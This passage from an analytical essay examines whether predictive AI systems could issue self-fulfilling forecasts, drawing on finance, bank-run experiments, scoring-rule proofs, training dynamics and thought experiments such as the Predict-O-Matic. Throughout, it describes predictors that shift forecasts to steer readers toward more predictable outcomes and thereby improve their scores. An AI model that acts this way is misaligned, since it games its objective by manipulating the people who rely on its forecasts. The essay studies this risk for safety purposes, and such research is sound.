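None of these studies shows a prediction that leads people to discover a new strategy and then comes true because of their response. The Go and chess studies involve new strategies, and the music market study involves self-confirmation.

I suspect this is partly because of what makes each setting easy to study.

In Go, the position on the board decides who wins, so researchers can measure a new move's quality largely regardless of who believes in it. In the music market, a song's popularity consists of people's choices, so beliefs strongly influence it, but the researchers could count downloads only for songs the site had listed in advance.

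Rankings of research ideas might combine the two, but neither Wen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues studied what human researchers do after reading a model's predictions. If a low ranking keeps everyone from trying an idea, as happened with K16, no result will show that the ranking was wrong.

The closest historical candidate comes from finance. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that "performativity" there can refer to theoretical models of a market that change the market. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, gives a price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed in advance. By the usual account, option prices matched the formula only loosely before its publication and closely afterwards. Traders began using it to set prices, and its reasoning also showed them how to profit when a price strayed too far from the formula's. Their trades then pushed the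 price back.

If that account is right, the formula gave many traders a new strategy and became more accurate because they used it. But there was no second options market without the formula to compare with, and prices might have become more consistent anyway as trading grew.

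## How strongly unusual outcomes confirm their own predictions

If the usual account is right, the Black–Scholes formula moved option prices some way towards its own predictions. Armstrong's first condition is that a predictive AI is more likely to lead people to unusual outcomes if unusual predictions confirm themselves in this way more strongly than ordinary ones. Armstrong had no data on this and argued from two invented cases in which a tiny quirk in people's behaviour means that only an extreme prediction can be correct.

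### A donor who gives a pound less than predicted

A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2 million, and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, he asks the charity's director to predict how much he will give. Whatever figure she names, he tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than she predicted.

Suppose a donor always gives a charity £1 less than a forecaster predicts, or nothing if she predicts zero. If she predicts £1,000,000, he gives £999,999. If she corrects her prediction to £999,999, he gives £999,998. Every prediction above zero is £1 too high, so the only correct prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing.

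A more generous donor gives £1 more than the prediction, up to his limit of £2,000,000. The only correct prediction is then £2,000,000, twice what he had meant to give. The result would be the same if either donor changed the figure by a penny or by £100. A higher limit would make the generous donor's gift larger, but the amount on the original cheque doesn't affect it.

If the donor's reaction changes abruptly at some prediction, there may be no correct prediction. Suppose the generous donor dislikes greed and gives nothing when the prediction is above £1,999,999. Every prediction up to that figure is £1 too low, and every prediction above it is too high by more than £1,999,999.

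Armstrong considered accepting any prediction that comes within £1 of the gift. For the first donor, every figure from zero to £2 million would then count as correct. The average of those figures is £1 million, which matches the original cheque only by coincidence, since the same predictions would have passed whatever the cheque's amount.

The incentive to predict zero is weak in any case. Under squared error, the penalty is 1 for predicting £1,000,000 and 0 for predicting zero. If the gifts also varied by a few hundred pounds for other reasons, the director would need hundreds of thousands of gifts to notice that her predictions were £1 off. If she lowered her prediction by £1 after each gift, she would need a million gifts to reach zero, though a predictor that already understood the donor could predict zero from the start.

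### A game in which pennies matter

Armstrong's second case is a game he called "Almost Free Lunches". Two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000, in pounds and pence. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and then the player who named the higher amount pays the other 2p. If they name the same amount, neither pays the other.

If both name £1,000,000, both receive it. But a player who expects her opponent to do this can name £999,999.99 and receive £1,000,000.01. Her opponent can work this out and name a penny less, and so on down what *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* calls the "stairway to hell". The only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to name zero. Without the 2p payment, both naming £1,000,000 would also be an equilibrium.

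Suppose a trusted forecaster tells each player what amount the other will name. Each player does best by naming a penny less than that, so every forecast above zero is a penny too high. The perverse donor caused the same problem, but here both players are acting sensibly.

People don't play this way when the penalty is small. Armstrong's game is a variant of the traveller's dilemma, which economists have often tested. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a teaching page, explains that the equilibrium is the lowest claim allowed, whatever the penalty, but that players in laboratories come close to it only when the penalty is high. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports that in a version with claims between 180 and 300, about 80% of players claimed 290 or more when the penalty was small, while about 80% made the lowest claim when it was large. In another version,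 38 of 45 game theorists claimed between 90 and 100, though they presumably knew that the equilibrium was the lowest claim.

Practice doesn't necessarily move people toward the minimum claim. When students played ten rounds with a minimum claim of 80 and a penalty of 10, their average claim started at about 180 and rose to 186 in the last five rounds.

These experiments don't measure a reaction function, because nobody announced forecasts in them. But they suggest that it would be hard to get players to follow a forecast of zero in Armstrong's game. A player who ignores the forecast loses 2p if her opponent believes it, and could win up to £1 million if her opponent ignores it too.

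### How closely outcomes would have to follow predictions

The donor and the game have something unusual in common, which is that the outcome moves by a full pound whenever the prediction does. A simple reaction function shows how much depends on this:

f(P) = D + b(P − D) + e

D is the baseline outcome, b is how closely the outcome follows the prediction, and e is a small constant push. If b is 0.5, raising the prediction by £100 raises the outcome by £50. Setting f(P) equal to P gives the self-confirming prediction:

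P = D + e/(1 − b)

So the push is multiplied by 1/(1 − b). The table below uses a baseline of £1,000,000 and a push of −£1. The last column shows how many times the forecaster must replace her prediction with the outcome that followed it to get halfway to the correct prediction.

| b | Self-confirming prediction | Distance from baseline | Corrections to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £999,998 | £2 | 1 |
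| 0.9 | £999,990 | £10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | £999,900 | £100 | 69 |
| 0.999999 | £0 | £1,000,000 | About 693,000 |

A small push has an extreme result only when b, the change in the outcome per unit change in the prediction, is close to 1. In the simulation by Armstrong and O'Rorke, b was 0.6, so the push was multiplied by 2.5. This made a large difference to a company's earnings, but not a very unusual one. When people react against a forecast, b is negative and the effect is smaller than the push. For drivers who avoid whichever road the forecast says will be crowded, b is −1, and the correct prediction moves by only half the push.

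This also holds when the reaction function isn't a straight line. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* notes that there is exactly one self-confirming prediction if the outcome always moves by less than a fixed fraction, b, of any change in the prediction. It follows that the distance between the self-confirming prediction and the baseline is at most the error from announcing the baseline, divided by 1 − b. If announcing the baseline gives an error of £1,000 and b is at most 0.8, the self-confirming prediction is within £5,000 of the baseline.

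Armstrong wrote that he would be nervous about trusting intuitions here, because approximations don't help. He is right about the donor, since a difference of one penny can completely change the outcome. But when reactions are weaker, knowing f approximately is enough to rule out extreme results, as long as the limit on b holds for every possible prediction, including those nobody has tried.

### How closely people follow announcements

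Economists have measured something like b in laboratory bank runs. Each participant has a deposit and chooses whether to withdraw it or wait. The slides of Arifovic (2019) list a long-term return of 2 for waiting and a short-term return of 1.33 or 1.54 for withdrawing, though payoffs also depend on how many others withdraw. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, participants also see random public announcements that predict how many will withdraw. The announcements contain no information about the bank, so they can come true only because people expect each other to follow them. In this setting, b is 1 if a group always does what the announcement predicts and 0 if the announcement makes no difference.

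Whether a bank run happens depends largely on the share of depositors who must wait for waiting to pay better than withdrawing. In *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) varied this share. Groups ended in or near a run when it was high, and with hardly any withdrawals when it was low. Both outcomes were possible only in a middle range, where a group's history had a lasting effect.

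Announcements seem to work under similar conditions. In *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, Arifovic and Jiang (2019) ran three versions of the game. In theory, participants could have coordinated on the announcement in all three, but they responded strongly in only one. According to Arifovic's slides, announcements have a greater effect when people are less certain what others will do.

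Public forecasts can have less influence on larger groups. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of ten with much larger ones. When waiting was risky enough, the large groups always settled on withdrawing, the worse outcome for everyone, and never followed the announcements. Small groups behaved differently, so an experimenter who tested only groups of ten would have overestimated how much a public forecast influences people.

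These results fit Armstrong's impression that real self-fulfilling predictions mostly occur where events could already easily go either way. But the results probably understate how much a good predictor would influence people. The participants' only reason to believe a random announcement was that others might believe it, whereas people who consult an AI with a long record of accurate forecasts have a much better reason to believe its predictions.

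### When a prediction suggests a new approach

Armstrong conceded that most real reactions to predictions are weaker than his donor's. A donation usually depends on several people and their reasons for giving, so raising the prediction by a pound does not raise the donation by a full pound, and nobody can give more than they have. He thought the outcome with a prediction would usually be fairly close to the outcome without one.

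He made an exception for predictions that suggest a new approach. If an AI names the most undervalued share on a stock exchange, people who had never considered that share will buy it. Another example is the owner who reads "£10 million" and risks her company on a neglected project.

The formula with b and e doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't adjust her behaviour gradually. Suppose she closes the firm if the forecast is below £20,000, carries on as usual if it is between £20,000 and £1 million, and looks for the gamble if it is higher. Her average profit is then zero, £100,000 or £10 million, and a forecast of any of these amounts would be correct.

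Within each range, the forecast doesn't affect her average earnings. For example, they are the same whether the AI predicts £90,000 or £110,000. A researcher who tested her with ordinary forecasts would find that b was zero and might conclude that £100,000 was the only self-confirming prediction, because results in the ordinary range would not reveal the other two.

A forecaster can reach the unusual outcome without first predicting the exact figure. If he announces £3 million, the owner takes the gamble and earns £10 million on average, so the forecaster can correct his forecast to £10 million and be right from then on. But if he starts at £100,000, he is already right and has no error to correct. To get from there to £10 million, he must at some point announce a figure more than ten times the firm's usual profit.

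A new approach can also fail to confirm its own prediction because its outcome isn't surprising enough. If the gamble were worth £800,000 on average, a forecast of £800,000 wouldn't prompt the owner to look for it, and any forecast high enough to make her look would be too high. So no single correct forecast could lead her to the gamble, even though it would be far better than her usual business.

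Armstrong's exception supports his worry better than his two examples do. In the examples, the donor and the game, people have to follow a prediction almost perfectly, which the experiments suggest is uncommon. In the exception, the owner only has to respond differently to a startling forecast than to ordinary ones, which plenty of people might do.

### Which correct prediction scores best

When several predictions would be correct, a predictor needs some way to choose between them. Suppose it picks the one with the best expected score. (Whether training would produce a predictor that does this is a separate question.)

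*Incentivizing honest performative predictions* uses the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw. The probability of a run after the forecast is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. The 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper announces 62%, the risk rises slightly above 62%, and repeated corrections take the forecast up to 90%. If it announces 50%, the risk is about 48%, and corrections take the forecast down to 10%.

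The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. For a correct forecast of an event with probability p, the expected score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Forecast of a run | Expected log score | Expected squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.325 | 0.09 |
| 60% | −0.673 | 0.24 |
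| 90% | −0.325 | 0.09 |

Both rules count against the 60% forecast, but they score a forecast that the bank is probably safe the same as one that it is probably about to fail. The same tie occurs in Heitzig's start-up example, where the founder's chance of success could be 10% or 90%. In both cases, the two forecasts tie because they are equally far from certainty.

The middle forecast would lose under any strictly proper scoring rule, because a graph of the expected score of correct forecasts against their probabilities curves upwards, like a hanging chain. A point between two others on such a curve must be lower than at least one of them. So a predictor that chooses between correct yes-or-no forecasts by their expected score will always choose the one with the lowest or highest probability.

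Some correct forecasts also score very badly. In Perdomo's constructed case, the predictions that explained none of the variation in outcomes also had the largest expected error of any possible prediction. For a simpler example, suppose that forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% for a bank are all self-confirming. The 50% forecast is correct, but its squared-error penalty of 0.25 is the largest a correct forecast can have.

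*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) argues more generally that when forecasts influence events, ordinary scoring rules need not favour good outcomes. The choice between the safe bank and the failing one has to rest on something besides accuracy. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the software around the predictor makes this choice and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

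### Scoring the company's options

The owner's three correct forecasts do not all have the same typical error. Suppose that her ordinary profits typically differ from their average by about £30,000 (their standard deviation). The gamble has a 60% chance of paying £16.7 million and otherwise pays nothing. A forecast of £10 million will therefore be £6.7 million too low if the gamble succeeds and £10 million too high if it fails.

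| Correct forecast | What the owner does | Expected squared error, in pounds squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Closes the firm | Almost 0 | Almost £0 |
| £100,000 | Carries on as usual | 9 × 10⁸ | £30,000 |
| £10 million | Takes the gamble | 6.7 × 10¹³ | £8.2 million |

The predictor scores by far the best when the firm closes, because a closed firm reliably earns nothing. Armstrong expected that forecasts of zero profit that lead to closure would become "quite standard". These scores support his guess for any predictor that selects its forecasts for accuracy.

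The gamble scores about 74,000 times worse than ordinary trading. To beat ordinary trading while still averaging £10 million, it could fail at most about once in 111,000 attempts. The gamble also scores worse when the forecast is a probability. If the question is whether the firm will earn more than £10 million, a forecast of 60% that leads to the gamble has a penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of almost 0%, after which the owner trades as usual, has almost no penalty.

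However, the comparison between the gamble and ordinary trading depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the AI gives a probability for every possible profit in whole pounds and is scored logarithmically, as language models are in training. Closing the firm still scores almost zero, the best possible score. Ordinary trading scores about −11.7 if profits follow a bell curve, because the AI has to spread its probability over tens of thousands of figures. The gamble scores −0.67 because it has only two possible results.

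Real gambles don't pay exact amounts. If the payoff from a success has a standard deviation of £1 million, the gamble scores about −9.8, which is still better than ordinary trading because a failure leaves exactly nothing. If profits after a failure are as uncertain as those from ordinary trading, the gamble scores about −14.5, which is worse than ordinary trading. Squared error depends on how many pounds the forecast misses by, whereas the logarithmic score depends on how much probability the AI could put on the exact result. A risky venture with a few sharply defined results can therefore do well under the logarithmic score and terribly under squared error.

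Accuracy usually favours predictable outcomes over new ventures, and it favours an unusual strategy only if that strategy gives tight control of the result. Suppose nobody in the owner's trade has ever sold a whole year's output in advance at a fixed price. If she sold hers that way, her profit might average £90,000 with a standard deviation of only £1,000. The expected squared error of a forecast of her profit would be 900 times smaller than under ordinary trading, even though she would earn less. A forecast of "£90,000, give or take £1,000" could lead her to this strategy. The precision would surprise her, though the size of the profit wouldn't, and she might ask herself how anyone could be so sure.

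She could also treat the forecast as a target. If the AI predicts a profit of £112,000 and the firm is heading for £118,000, she can bring forward a purchase and finish almost exactly on the forecast. Any figure she can reach then comes true, so b is close to 1 and the errors are small. An extreme version would be a forecast that led someone to build a powerful AI, if that AI could deliver exactly the predicted profit.

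### Predictable outcomes and good ones

The results of untried strategies are generally hard to predict. A predictor has few past cases to judge them by, and new ventures often have a wide range of possible results even for someone who understands them well. So a predictor that favoured accurate forecasts would mostly steer people away from new ventures, which counts against the simplest version of Armstrong's worry.

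An AI that only makes predictions might steer people toward worse outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that predicts share prices for investors who trade on its answers. If it predicts a fall, the investors sell and the price falls. They write that "Highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones". Heitzig lists a preference for more predictable worlds among the hidden goals that a system could develop if it were free to choose between correct answers.

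People might refuse to go along with a forecast that looks bad. Hubinger and colleagues considered this protection and found two problems with it. One is that if people act only on forecasts that look good, a predictor that selects for accuracy has an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good to the reader, whether or not they are good. For example, the owner might sign the fixed-price contract because £90,000 with no worries looks attractive, and never learn that she had given up £10,000 a year for a better forecast.

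Second, a bad outcome can happen even when everyone can see that it is bad. If a depositor reads that a bank run is 90% likely and believes it, she withdraws her savings to protect them, even though she would much prefer that nobody withdrew.

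## Whether training rewards a predictor for changing what it predicts

To improve its score by choosing forecasts that change events, a predictor must take into account its own effect on those events, and training may or may not teach it to do that.

Suppose an AI publishes the probability p that a new film will make a profit. Some people prefer films they expect to do well, so a high forecast helps a little:

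f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7)

Each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the film's true chance. The only self-confirming forecast is 70%, but under squared error a forecast of about 76.7% scores better. It raises the film's true chance to only 71.3%, so it is more than 5 points too high, yet its expected penalty is about 0.2073, compared with 0.2100 for the 70% forecast.

Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% adds about 0.00006 to the misreporting part of the penalty. It also makes the film's success slightly more certain, which takes about 0.0008 off the uncertainty part, or about 13 times as much. Each further rise adds more to the misreporting part, and the two changes balance at 76.7%.

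Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. A prediction p* is performatively stable if choosing p = p* gives the best S(p, f(p*)), with the true probability held fixed at f(p*). It is performatively optimal if choosing p = p* gives the best S(p, f(p)), where the true probability changes with the prediction. In the film example, 70% is stable and 76.7% is optimal. A system that fits observed outcomes without accounting for its influence on them will look for the stable prediction, and one that accounts for that influence will look for the optimal one.

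### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

The film is a typical case. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%. A correct forecast can score best only if changing it slightly brings no gain. Under squared error, that happens if f is flat at that point or if the forecast is exactly 50%, where a small change in either direction barely makes the outcome more certain. A random smooth function almost never meets the diagonal at such a point.

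A report that is almost never exactly right could still be off by only a millionth, so the size of the error matters more. For yes-or-no questions under squared error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is at most the slope of f times the report's distance from 50%. For the film, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7 points, or 5.3 points, which equals the error above. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so with a slope of 0.2 the error cannot exceed 10 points.

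The table below keeps 70% as the self-confirming forecast and varies how strongly audiences react.

| Slope of f | Best-scoring forecast | Film's true chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | None |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 5.3 points |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

At the steeper slopes, the best-scoring forecast is complete certainty. The error then shrinks as the slope approaches 1, because the film's prospects change almost as much as the forecast does.

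A different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only for questions with two possible outcomes. The proof uses exponential rules, which make the penalty for misreporting a large fixed multiple of the gain from moving the outcome. These rules are hardly practical, because keeping the error below 1 point when the slope is 0.2 requires penalizing a small misreport about 9 million times as heavily when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. A network trained this way would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. The paper proves that every rule with such a tight guarantee has penalties that are uneven in this way.

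With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness. One set of simulations used five outcomes, 948 random linear reaction functions and a squared-error rule. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. Moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives about the same distance.

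All these results describe the best-scoring report. They apply to an actual AI only if something has pushed it towards that report.

### What gradient descent leaves out

Neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how small changes to the network would have changed its penalty on past examples, then adjusts the network to reduce that penalty.

For the film, if the true chance stays at q, the penalty changes at the rate 2(p − q) as p changes. When p and q are both 0.7, this rate is zero and training stops. Counting the forecast's influence on the film would add a second term, the slope of f times (1 − 2p). This term is 0.2 × (−0.4), or −0.08, so a higher forecast would lower the penalty. Ordinary training never calculates this term because it treats the recorded outcome as a fixed number that doesn't depend on the forecast.

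Retraining on fresh outcomes therefore leads to the stable prediction. If the AI starts by announcing 90% for films like this one, 74% of them make a profit. After retraining on those results, it announces 74%, and 70.8% make a profit. The next round gives 70.2%, and later rounds approach 70%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions* proves that, under suitable conditions, several learning methods end at or near self-confirming predictions. Prediction markets in which each trader is small do too, since a small trader can't move the forecast enough to profit from its effect.

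A predictor with no reward for influence can still do damage. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts less than 70%, these patients get no extra care and die more often than predicted, so training raises the prediction. If it predicts more than 70%, they get the extra care and mostly live, so training lowers the prediction. The prediction hovers around the threshold, so about 70% of these patients die on average, although giving all of them the extra care would reduce this to 20%.

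Even more patients would die under a model that maximised its score. It would predict a death rate of exactly 70%, so nobody would get the extra care and 90% would die. The forecast would be 20 points too low but would still score better than any other. In this example, the missing term therefore accounts for 20 deaths in every 100 patients, and the feedback loop accounts for another 50.

### The Predict-O-Matic

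Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents the dispute about training through conversations at a company that has built a prediction machine. An intern points out that many predictions might be self-fulfilling, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's output closer to the answer it should have given last time, so the machine might never arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy and could keep cycling through different predictions.

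In Demski's story, an economist compares the machine to a prediction market. If several strategies inside it compete for credit by improving on the current forecast, a strategy can earn credit by causing a surprise that only it predicted. Suppose the market gives an event a 1% chance, and a trader raises this to 90% and then makes the event happen. Under logarithmic scoring, the trader gains ln 90, or about 4.5, whereas a trader who agrees with an accurate market gains nothing. This competition would reward unpredictability, the opposite of the danger the intern had in mind. Demski didn't endorse any one character's theory.

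*Predictors as Agents* argued for something like the intern's view, but its author later retracted the argument. In one example, an AI's prediction could lead two colleagues either to denounce each other or to make peace, and the post claimed that the AI would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict. The correction considers a model that makes one self-confirming prediction 70% of the time and another 30%. The outcomes then occur in the same proportions, so training doesn't push the model to change those proportions, even if the rarer outcome is easier to predict. The model gets better at describing each outcome but doesn't learn to predict the easier one more often.

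I find the correction convincing, but a slower effect is still possible. Suppose many company owners ask an AI whether they will close their firms, and it answers yes or no in the proportions it saw in its training data. Owners who are told they will close always do, and 1% of those who are told they will carry on close anyway. If the AI starts by telling 1% of owners that they will close, about 2% do. After retraining, it tells 2%, and about 3% close. After 69 rounds, about half the owners close, and eventually nearly all do.

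The forecast of closure spreads because it confirms itself slightly more reliably than the alternative, not because anything in this process rewards the AI for closing firms. So Armstrong's first condition, how strongly unusual predictions confirm themselves, can matter even for a system that only copies what it observes. But the AI would have had no closures to copy if it had never predicted one and no owner had ever closed a firm.

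### Whether a predictor needs to recognise itself

Two days after Demski's story appeared, John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that a predictor need not treat itself as part of the world it predicts. Its model of the world might include a machine on a desk that makes good forecasts, but ordinary training doesn't label that machine as "me". To simulate the machine's next forecast in detail, the predictor would have to simulate a machine simulating a machine, without end, so it would probably use a rough description instead. Maxwell offered the prize for a convincing account of how this could go wrong.

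One answer is that training tends to favour simple models. If a network needs to describe a prediction system in the world that is similar to its own, it could save space by using the same machinery to make predictions and to describe that system. But this only matters if the training data contain enough information about the predictor to make describing it useful.

A predictor may not need to recognize itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell suggested that believing in very accurate predictors could be enough. Suppose a system doesn't know that it is the machine on the desk, but has learned that the machine's forecasts always come true and that it usually forecasts disaster. Asked about next year, the system expects the machine to forecast disaster and people to respond, so it forecasts disaster. People then respond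 to that forecast, and it comes true.

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) describes another route. Self-supervised learning hides part of a file and trains a system to fill in the gap. To do this well, the system may need to predict what comes later. After "I bought", for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows the article.

Suppose an engineer asks such a system to name a promising material for solar cells, and then always gives it articles about that material. Suppose also that articles about pyrite are mostly baffling and articles about hematite are clear. If the system compares whole continuations of the file, it may rate "hematite" followed by a sensible article as more plausible than "pyrite" followed by nonsense. Its answer would then depend partly on the text it predicts will follow.

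A commenter pointed out that this is a mistake in reasoning. If "pyrite" leads to a baffling article, the system should predict a baffling article after "pyrite", but it need not assign the word itself a lower probability. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system relying on rough shortcuts might make the mistake anyway, as people do.

Byrnes also imagined a system that outputs a plea for easy data in the middle of a file, so that someone might feed it endless zeros. The plea would be a very poor guess at the next word, but the thousand guesses after it would be nearly perfect, so the total score might be excellent. The same commenter replied that gradient descent penalises the bad guess where it occurs and gives it no credit for the easy guesses that follow. Byrnes answered that the behaviour could still appear as a side effect of useful habits, such as looking for patterns everywhere, including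 in the system's own processing.

By 2021, Byrnes was arguing in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that a learner corrected only after the event has no incentive to represent its own processing as having effects on the world. The two positions are compatible, because a behaviour can arise without an incentive, though it is less likely to, especially if it requires extra machinery.

### How the missing incentive could return

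Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately includes that influence in the gradient: search, selection, generalisation, and development by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

A predictor that searches might generate several candidate forecasts, estimate how well each would score once published, and output the best. A programmer could build this in, or training could produce it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines models that have learned to search, and how the objective of that search might differ from the one used in training. A system that searches for the best explanation of its data will fit outcomes as they are, but one that searches for the best score after publication will announce 76.7% for the film.

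Selection can reward influence even when each network learns in the ordinary way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple task. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero if it ignores its influence on later steps. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

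Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never made the false prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often began to make the false prediction. The scoring rule had not changed, but the replacement step could favour learners that had made their later predictions easier.

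A second task had a similar result. In each round, a learner could take half a point but would then lose a full point in the next round. Its training counted only the current round, so it should always have taken the half point. Plain learners did, but population-based training often produced learners that gave it up. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of the five runs shown, even without selection between learners. The learner's current choice tended to match its previous one, so its estimates mixed up the effects of the two choices. Krueger and colleagues' results therefore show that even without selection, a method designed to ignore the future can pick up an incentive to influence it.

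They also simulated a news recommender whose articles changed readers' interests and affected which readers came back. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Among predictors of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused more drift only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker predictors couldn't exploit their influence on readers. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner got the benefits of each one's influence, mostly fixed the problem in the two simple tasks but not in the recommender.

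Recommendations changed readers by design in the simulation, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders do this. They do show that changing the training method can increase the influence while the measure of success stays the same.

Hudson's later experiments tested the missing term by including in training the effect of predictions on the decision-maker's choice. In a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, a network predicted the result of each action and a decision-maker chose between them. Predictions became more accurate for the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner and at a lower level.

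Hudson then took networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker and removed the term, which is comparable to training them only on historical data. The steering decreased, but less than under a method that makes predictors compete. This is good evidence that the term matters, but Hudson included it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident.

Generalisation is harder to test because the relevant difference doesn't show during training. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which no outcome ever depended on its predictions. Such an oracle could report its honest estimate, or it could report whatever maximises its expected score. On the historical data, both kinds of oracle give the same answers and get the same penalties. Once people read their forecasts, the honest oracle reports 70% for the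 film and the other reports 76.7%.

They think honest reporting is somewhat more likely. Both oracles have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser needs an extra calculation that doesn't improve its score in training. I think that is a reasonable guess for simple forecasts, though it depends on training favouring the shorter calculation. It also doesn't settle whether the honest oracle describes the world where people read its forecast or the one where nobody does.

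A system developed without gradient updates, Hudson's last route, would need its own analysis because the argument about the missing term wouldn't apply to it.

### Resolved questions and live ones

Most of this disagreement depends on where the outcomes come from. If a developer trains a forecaster on questions that were settled last year, its forecasts can't change the answers, but a forecast can affect its own score if people read it and act on it before the developer scores it.

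The table compares the expected penalties for two forecasts about films like the one above.

| Source of outcomes | Announce 70% | Announce 76.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions, with 70% successes | 0.2100 | 0.2144 |
| Live questions, with readers who react | 0.2100 | 0.2073 |

This matters most for reinforcement learning, which tries different outputs and makes the better-rated ones more likely. Unlike ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes, it works without information about why one output earned more than another. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward influence by itself, since it favours a forecast of 70% when the questions are already settled. When the questions are live, it can favour 76.7%, even if the system has never been told that its forecasts affect ticket sales.

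The reward is weak when readers barely react. A developer would need to announce each of the two forecasts for about 50,000 live films to tell them apart by two standard errors. But if the slope were 0.6, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a forecast of 100% would score best, and about 70 films per forecast would be enough to show that it beats a forecast of 70%. So live training is most likely to teach a predictor to influence people where they already follow forecasts closely.

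Language models first learn to predict text from a fixed collection of documents, which their guesses can't alter. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to rank research ideas also learned from finished experiments, so nothing its users did could improve its training score. However, developers train new models on text that people wrote after reading older models' answers, which creates a slower feedback loop. If the new models only fit that text, this loop should lead towards stable predictions, as with repeated retraining on films.

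Developers can also reintroduce the incentive after training. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a forecaster on settled questions, gives each to a different group of customers, and keeps the version whose live forecasts are most accurate. A version that happens to push its own customers towards predictable choices has an advantage, just as in population-based training. If all ten versions forecast the same events, much of that advantage disappears, because an event that becomes more predictable is easier for all of them to forecast. A developer who says that a product "only predicts" therefore leaves out the most important fact here, which is whether the product's training or selection ever used outcomes that its own forecasts could affect.

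In 2019 Byrnes asked readers to find out by experiment whether language models make manipulative predictions, and under exactly what conditions. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Hudson don't settle the question, because they used small learners in artificial environments. A direct test could ask a language model questions that each have two self-confirming answers, equally common in its training data, where one answer leads to a much more predictable outcome. A model that only fits its data should give both answers about equally often, whether or not anyone will act on them. If the model favoured the answer with the more predictable outcome only when it was given signs that people would act on it, that would be evidence that it was choosing predictions for their effects.

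## Whether a predictor could find unusual self-confirming predictions

Even if training rewards a predictor for influencing events, the predictor can only publish predictions it can find. This is Armstrong's second condition. A commenter on his 2019 post objected that a simple sequence predictor, which learns to continue a record of past data, could never meet that condition. If nobody has yet responded to a forecast by doing something unheard of, the record contains no such response to learn from.

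Armstrong had already conceded that a system with a long history of ordinary stock-market forecasts was unlikely to hit suddenly on a highly manipulative one. But he feared it could get there gradually. People change their behaviour a little even after ordinary forecasts, so the AI could learn which forecasts confirm themselves best. It would slowly get better at influencing its readers, until exotic predictions were a continuation of what it was already doing.

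The strength of the objection depends on the record the predictor learns from. A list of share prices doesn't describe how people react to forecasts. But language models learn from text that includes many accounts of people who heard a startling forecast and acted on it, such as Merton's example of the bank and, by now, Armstrong's example of the company owner. A model could combine parts of these accounts into a reaction that appears in none of them. It might still rate that reaction as very unlikely, just as AlphaGo gave a very low probability to a human playing its most famous move.

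### What gradual learning would need

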